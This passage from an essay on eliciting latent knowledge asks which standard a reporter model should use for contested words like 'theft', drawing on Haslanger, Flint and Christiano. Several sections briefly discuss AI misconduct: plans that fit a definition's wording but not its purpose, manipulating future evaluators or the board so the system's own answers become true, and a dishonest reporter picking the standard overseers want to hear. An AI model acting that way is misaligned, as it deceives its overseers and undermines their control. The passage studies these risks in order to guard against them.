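Haslanger argues that a concept's place in people's activities matters as well as its exact boundary. When people at the scene of an accident shout that somebody dehydrated needs water, steam won't help, although it is H2O. She thinks that if drinkable water became scarce enough, "water" might come to apply only to the drinkable kind, and we could reasonably say that the concept had survived. She recommends asking what function a concept serves and, where necessary, changing what it applies to so that it serves that function better.

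A reporter could use the same idea to classify the courier's removal. If "theft" serves to identify people who deserve punishment, variant B shouldn't count, since nobody in it was dishonest. Under an insurance policy, "theft" serves to identify losses that the insurer has agreed to cover, and variant B might well count. Variant A is theft for both purposes, and variant C is theft for neither. The reporter can often tell which purpose is relevant from whether the staff are about to call the police or fill in a claim form.

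Herman Cappelen, whom Haslanger is answering, doubts that words have functions of this kind. "Salmon" is useful because it lets us talk about salmon. Beyond that, people can use a word for almost anything. They use "freedom" to promote, mock and undermine freedom, and Cappelen thinks none of these is the word's real function. If the function of "theft" is just to let us talk about theft, it can't help with variant B.

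Amie Thomasson replies that people can open paint tins with screwdrivers, but that isn't what screwdrivers are for. To find a concept's function, she would ask what it enables people to do that they couldn't do as well without it, and why that would have kept it in use. Haslanger prefers to define functions relative to a system. For example, bees are pollinators in one kind of farming and producers in another. Their role in each is an objective fact, but people choose which system to look at based on what they want to explain.

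This answers Cappelen but raises a harder problem, because some functions are bad. Haslanger draws on Claudia Goldin's history of women's work in the United States between 1870 and 1922. Most white women in paid work were unmarried and expected to leave when they married, so they had little reason or opportunity to learn skills that would raise their wages. Marriage therefore helped to keep men's and women's jobs separate, which was one of its functions in that system. Nobody would want a reporter to decide whether a couple is married by asking which answer best preserves job segregation. Haslanger would judge the systems themselves, partly on moral grounds, and she deliberately offers no rule for doing so. A reporter that followed her would have to make moral judgments or rely on somebody else's.

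Her proposal is also about improving concepts, whereas the staff are asking about the concept they already have. If the reporter adopts a better one without telling them, they will misunderstand its answer. Thinking about function seems more useful to a board rewriting its rules than to a reporter applying them.

### Agreeing on a definition first

The staff could decide before the vault opens what "theft" will mean in the reporter's answers. They might write that a removal is a theft unless the owner ordered it or someone then on the register of signatories signed for it. By this definition, variant A is theft and variant C isn't. The definition also gives the reporter a definite answer about variant B, which is theft if the company deletes names at midnight on the last day, but not if it deletes a name only when a replacement arrives.

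This can work well for measurement. Haslanger adapts an example of Kripke's in which people define the metre as the length of a certain stick, which is 39 inches long. Few people have access to the stick, so they later redefine the metre by a physical phenomenon that anyone can reproduce, which makes it 39.3701 inches. Haslanger thinks it is plausible that they have kept the concept and corrected its content, and she cites a count of at least six real changes in how people fix the metre since 1798. In her example, a corridor 392 inches long is more than ten metres by the old definition (390 inches) and less than ten by the new one (393.7 inches). A reporter must therefore know which definition is in force.

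The main danger is that a search for plans will find ones that fit the definition's wording but not its purpose. If a robber forces a registered signatory to sign at gunpoint, the signature is real and the definition doesn't count the removal as theft. The staff might have been safer with the vague word. They can add clauses about threats and other tricks as they discover them, but a powerful system may need only one trick that they haven't thought of. They would do better to ask about the facts as well and treat the definition as a first filter.

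Repairing a definition also requires some agreement about its purpose. People could improve the metre because they knew they wanted a stable and convenient unit of length. Haslanger points out that most concepts weren't introduced with a clear aim. The staff would agree at once that robbery at gunpoint is "theft", but they might never agree on how to repair a definition of "harmful", since people disagree about what to compare the outcome with.

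Outsiders can misunderstand a stipulated word too. A police officer who hears that the reporter recorded a "theft" won't know that the word means a removal by someone who wasn't on the register. An unfamiliar phrase such as "unlisted removal" would be less likely to mislead.

### Answering as informed people would

The reporter could answer with what it predicts the staff would say if they knew and understood everything the model knows about the night, made no mistakes in reasoning, and had time to compare the case with others. David Brink's account of moral words relies on a similar idea, and so does Diaz-Leon's method of describing cases fully to competent speakers.

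This may sound like the human simulator, since both predict people's judgments. But the simulator's imagined people have only the observations, while these people know what happened. Let w be a complete history of the night, and let J(w) be 1 if people who knew that history would call it theft and 0 if they wouldn't. The model isn't certain which history is the true one, so the reporter averages over them:

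P(informed people would call it theft) = Σ P(w | p) · J(w)

Here p is everything the predictor has inferred. People judge whether each possible history is a theft, and the model supplies the probability of each history. If the forgeries in variant A are good, someone who sees only the footage and the papers might put the chance of theft at 2 percent, and the human simulator reports 2 percent. If the model gives the forgery a probability near 100 percent, the reporter's answer is also close to 100 percent.

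In variant C, informed staff would say that it wasn't theft. Their verdict in variant B is less certain. They might reason that officers stay in post so that the company always has somebody who can sign, and conclude that the rule should cover signatories. They would then say that the signer had authority and that there was no theft. Or they might remain divided, leaving the reporter with no single verdict to predict.

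Their verdict could also depend on how the reflection happened. Christiano and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, in which someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful, and nothing in their thinking along the way looks wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the viewer with the people the viewer would have become after watching other advertisements. Almost all of those people would think a future full of paperclips was bad, so the exception is suspicious even if nobody can find the manipulation.

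A reporter could do something similar for the staff by predicting their verdict under many equally fair presentations of the evidence. If the predicted verdict is "no theft" in 95 out of 100 presentations, the other five verdicts are probably due to how the evidence was presented. If the verdicts split evenly, reflection doesn't settle the question.

Christiano and colleagues see a problem with relying on what usually happens. People might stay sane only in a narrow range of atmospheres and slowly lose their judgment in all the others. Most possible atmospheres would then lead to crazy conclusions, so those conclusions would look normal. They propose favouring conditions close to the ones people are adapted to. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which differences between conditions matter.

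### Whether concepts can grow without values

ARC's restriction to narrow questions is attractive partly because it seems to keep values out of the reporter. The reporter learns concepts such as "diamond" from questions with objective answers, people find out from it what a plan would do, and they use their own values to decide whether they want that. Robert Miles, who works on explaining AI safety, argued after conversations with Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi that this separation fails in strange situations:

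1. The training data contain only value-neutral questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal.
2. Complex plans can lead to situations so unfamiliar that people would have to revise or extend their concepts.
3. How people do this depends partly on their values.
4. The training data contain no information about those values.
5. So the data can't determine how the concepts apply in such situations.

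Flint gives an everyday example of the third step. At a paragliding event, the organisers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots, for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a valid licence. The organisers could reasonably classify this pilot in more than one way, and they chose according to what they were trying to achieve. The board would do the same if it decided whether a signatory is an officer.

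Flint then tried to develop the argument into a proof. He imagines an automatic method that takes a predictor and some correctly labelled easy cases, and produces a reporter. The method guarantees that the reporter never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that it correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones. People could add that case to the easy ones and run the method again with a new predictor. If they could always find a suitable predictor, they could repeat this until they had covered every case, using only labels that contain nothing about values. Flint finds this incredible and doubts that any such method exists. He admits he has no formal proof, and he doesn't deny that people could find their concepts in a model by studying it piece by piece.

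One objection from readers was that no real method is certain to be right. If each round has a 99 percent chance of adding no false "yes", the chance of getting through a hundred rounds without one is 37 percent. Flint suggested cross-checking reporters trained on different sensors, but another reader answered that their mistakes might coincide. Others objected that repeating the rounds can't create information that the first labels lacked. Flint agreed, but said that the rounds might be steps in one long inference, and that it is unclear how much information the first labels contain.

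A program can also improve forever without covering every case. Suppose it sorts essays by topic and can handle only short ones. In each round, it learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of a text. It improves every round but never learns to sort an essay with many words.

The most damaging objection is that Flint's argument may depend on cases he excluded at the start. He begins by leaving out every case in which the question has no objective answer. He then concludes that the method would require knowledge of people's values, based on cases where people would have to adjust the concept itself. If he had already left those cases out, the process never reaches them. A related suggestion was that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and the planner could choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe.

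Flint replies that a reporter needs to know people's values even to recognise when it has gone too far, and the example of the mirror-image dog supports him. A rule against mirror images would be needlessly strict for diamonds, and there would always be another transformation nobody had thought to forbid. But "healthy" is a value-laden word, so the example is weaker evidence about whether a reporter could safely extend "on the pedestal".

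Flint also asks where the information about values could have come from, if not from the labels. One possible source is the predictor, which may have learned from a world full of people who argue about rules and change them. A model that can predict those arguments has a good deal of information about how people extend their concepts, but value-neutral labels can't make the reporter use it. Miles's claim therefore holds up fairly well as a claim about what the labels determine, though it doesn't show that the model lacks the information. To answer as informed people would, a reporter needs training examples or instructions that involve values.

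### Leaving it to the future

Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid much of this by leaving the hard questions to people's future selves. They sketch a procedure in which a person uses the reporter to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now and picks one. For example, they would pick a version who has eaten over one who has missed a meal. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on through a long series. The AI predicts these choices and acts as the last person in the series would want. Each person only has to say whom they would trust next, so nobody in the series has to evaluate the distant future.

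In variant B, this approach favours plans that keep the diamond recoverable. The system might get the recipient to leave it in a bank until the board has ruled, so that nobody has to extend the meaning of "theft" tonight. The discussion *how is arc planning to use elk* describes ARC's aim similarly: people should decide how they want to reflect, what they value, and when AI becomes part of that process, rather than deploying it because competitors are about to.

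A long series of choices can go wrong gradually. If each daily choice has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving good judgment, the chance that it lasts a year is about 69 percent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. That is true, but in ordinary life no powerful system benefits from making tomorrow's person easy to please. To remove this incentive, they propose that people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating the people whose lives are being judged. They admit that serious complications remain.

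Waiting is also risky, since the recipient may sell the diamond rather than agree to leave it in a bank. When the board meets, its members will still need a way to decide whether the diamond was stolen. Delegation gives the board time to think and changes who answers, but it isn't itself a standard of translation.

On a more radical view, the future helps to determine what people's words refer to now. Iikawa and Sasaki defend this for words such as "gold" in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*. In the eighteenth century, people identified gold as the metal that dissolves only in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Platinum does too, so when people came across it, they could have decided to call it gold as well. Supporters think "gold" would then have covered platinum all along.

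Iikawa and Sasaki state two conditions. First, a word refers to whatever uniquely fits its core description in a relevant later theory, which is the description that explains the thing's other properties. Second, speakers at different times refer to the same thing if the later theory keeps some of the earlier speakers' beliefs and its core description explains those shared beliefs. Antoine Lavoisier wrongly thought that oxygen was the source of all acids, but modern chemists agree with him about which experiments produce it, and their theory explains why those experiments do. By the second condition, then, he was talking about oxygen.

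Iikawa and Sasaki contrast this with Mark Wilson's story about islanders who see an aeroplane for the first time and call it a "bird". If they had found it crashed on the ground, they would have called it a "house". Wilson concludes that before the islanders saw the aeroplane, it was indeterminate whether "bird" applied to aeroplanes. Iikawa and Sasaki object that if we treated "water" this way, a sixteenth-century speaker who called XYZ water would have said something indeterminate, whereas they think the speaker said something false.

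Reinikainen has two objections to views like Iikawa and Sasaki's. The first is that there must be a difference between fixing what earlier speakers meant and merely thinking that one has. Iikawa and Sasaki reply that later theorists can fail, for example if the experiment Lavoisier actually performed couldn't have produced oxygen. The second objection is that later events add nothing to an explanation of what earlier speakers did. Iikawa and Sasaki reply that we need the later theory to judge whether the earlier speakers succeeded in referring to anything.

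Their proposal is about natural kinds, and it doesn't transfer easily to "theft". The later theory of oxygen explains why Lavoisier's samples behaved as they did, but if the board rules next month that signatories are officers, that won't explain anything about earlier transfers.

It would also be dangerous to let future usage decide what the reporter's words mean now, because a system could then make its own answers true. As in the case of the fakes that people came to call diamonds, the usage could change after the answer was given. The system could report that there was no theft and then persuade the board to adopt a rule that what happened wasn't theft. A standard based on what the present staff would say after fair reflection doesn't give the system this opportunity.

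### Sixty percent or ninety

So far, the model has known which variant occurred. Suppose it isn't sure, and gives variant A a probability of 0.60, variant B 0.30 and variant C 0.10. Variant A is theft on every admissible definition, that is, every precise definition that respects the settled uses of the word. Variant B is theft on some admissible definitions, and variant C on none. So:

- P(theft on all admissible definitions) = 0.60
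- P(theft on at least one) = 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90

The difference, 0.30, is the probability that the question is indeterminate.

Counting variant B as half a theft would give a single figure of 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.75, but the reporter would also say 75 percent if it gave variant A 0.75, variant C 0.25 and variant B nothing. In that second case, the staff would have their answer once they found out whether the papers were forged. With the original probabilities, even a perfect investigation has a 30 percent chance of leaving the question open. The weight of one half is also arbitrary, and other weights would give anything from 60 to 90 percent.

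Investigating and deciding change the two figures in different ways. The second row below assumes that the papers are genuine in both variant B and variant C:

| What happens next | Theft on all admissible definitions | Theft on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| An expert proves that the papers are genuine | 0 | 0.75 |
| The company decides that variant B counts as theft | 0.90 | 0.90 |
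| The company decides that variant B doesn't count | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The expert rules out variant A, which raises the probability of variant B to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The staff have learned a lot, but the gap between the figures has grown because the remaining case is probably the unclear one. The company's decision closes the gap without anyone learning what happened that night. Naming an authority can also close it. For example, if the staff are asking about English criminal law and nobody in variant B was dishonest, both figures are 0.60.

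The two figures also help the staff decide whether they need to settle the definition now. Suppose they will call the police if the probability of theft is at least 0.80. That threshold lies between 0.60 and 0.90, so whether they should call depends on how they classify variant B, and the board should meet to settle the definition. If their threshold is 0.50, they should call in either case and can leave the definition for later. If the report had given only a figure of 75 percent, staff using the 0.80 threshold would have decided not to call, without knowing that the decision depended on a choice of definition.

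Somebody has to decide which definitions are admissible, and the model may be unsure about that too. A careful lawyer might find that the company's rules settle variant B. Suppose the model assigns a 20 percent chance that the rules, properly read, make it theft, 20 percent that they make it not theft, and 60 percent that they leave it open. The lower figure is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.66 and the upper figure is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.84. The range is narrower because some of what looked like indeterminacy may be ignorance of what the rules already require.

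### Matching standards to words

The standards suit different kinds of words:

| Standard | Artifact terms ("pencil", "lock") | Institutional terms ("owner", "theft") | Evaluative terms ("harmful", "wrong", "safe") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the facts | Works well, since form, use and the maker's intention are usually easy to describe | Works if the report includes the rules as well as the events | Gives people the consequences and leaves the verdict to them |
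| Defer to an authority | Helps with trade terms, but few others have an authority | Fits best where the authority's rules cover the case | Works only if the question names a standard, such as a museum's risk limit |
| Ask what the word is for | Works for things with one clear use | Helps people revise rules more than apply them | Depends on the values in dispute |
| Stipulate a definition | Works well for stock lists and safety rules | Works within the group that adopts it | Works for a risk threshold or a baseline for harm, but not for "wrong" |
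| Answer as informed people would | Rarely necessary | Fills gaps if competent members would agree | Fits best if people would agree after reflection |

No standard in the table works for every kind of word, so it makes sense to combine them. When the staff ask whether there was a theft, the reporter could first check whether all the admissible definitions give the same answer. If they do, it answers yes or no. If they don't, it checks whether the staff have named an authority or agreed on a definition that covers the case. If they have done neither, the reporter gives the facts that make the definitions disagree, says who could settle the matter, and adds its best prediction of what the staff would say after reflection, labelled as a prediction. In variant B, the staff would learn that the signer's year had ended, that the rules don't settle whether the signer had authority, and that the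 board can decide.

A combined report can look contradictory. The recipient may own the diamond under civil law even though removing it was theft under the company's manual, so the reporter has to name the standard behind each answer. A dishonest reporter could also choose, for each question, whichever standard gives the answer its overseers want to hear.

The staff can prevent this by fixing the order of the standards before they ask anything. That is also a stipulation, but it's easier than completely defining theft because they don't have to foresee every way a diamond might leave a vault. If a removal wasn't theft under the law but the staff still think, after careful reflection, that it was, the order determines which answer the reporter gives first. The staff could still be wrong to put the law, or their own judgment, at the top.
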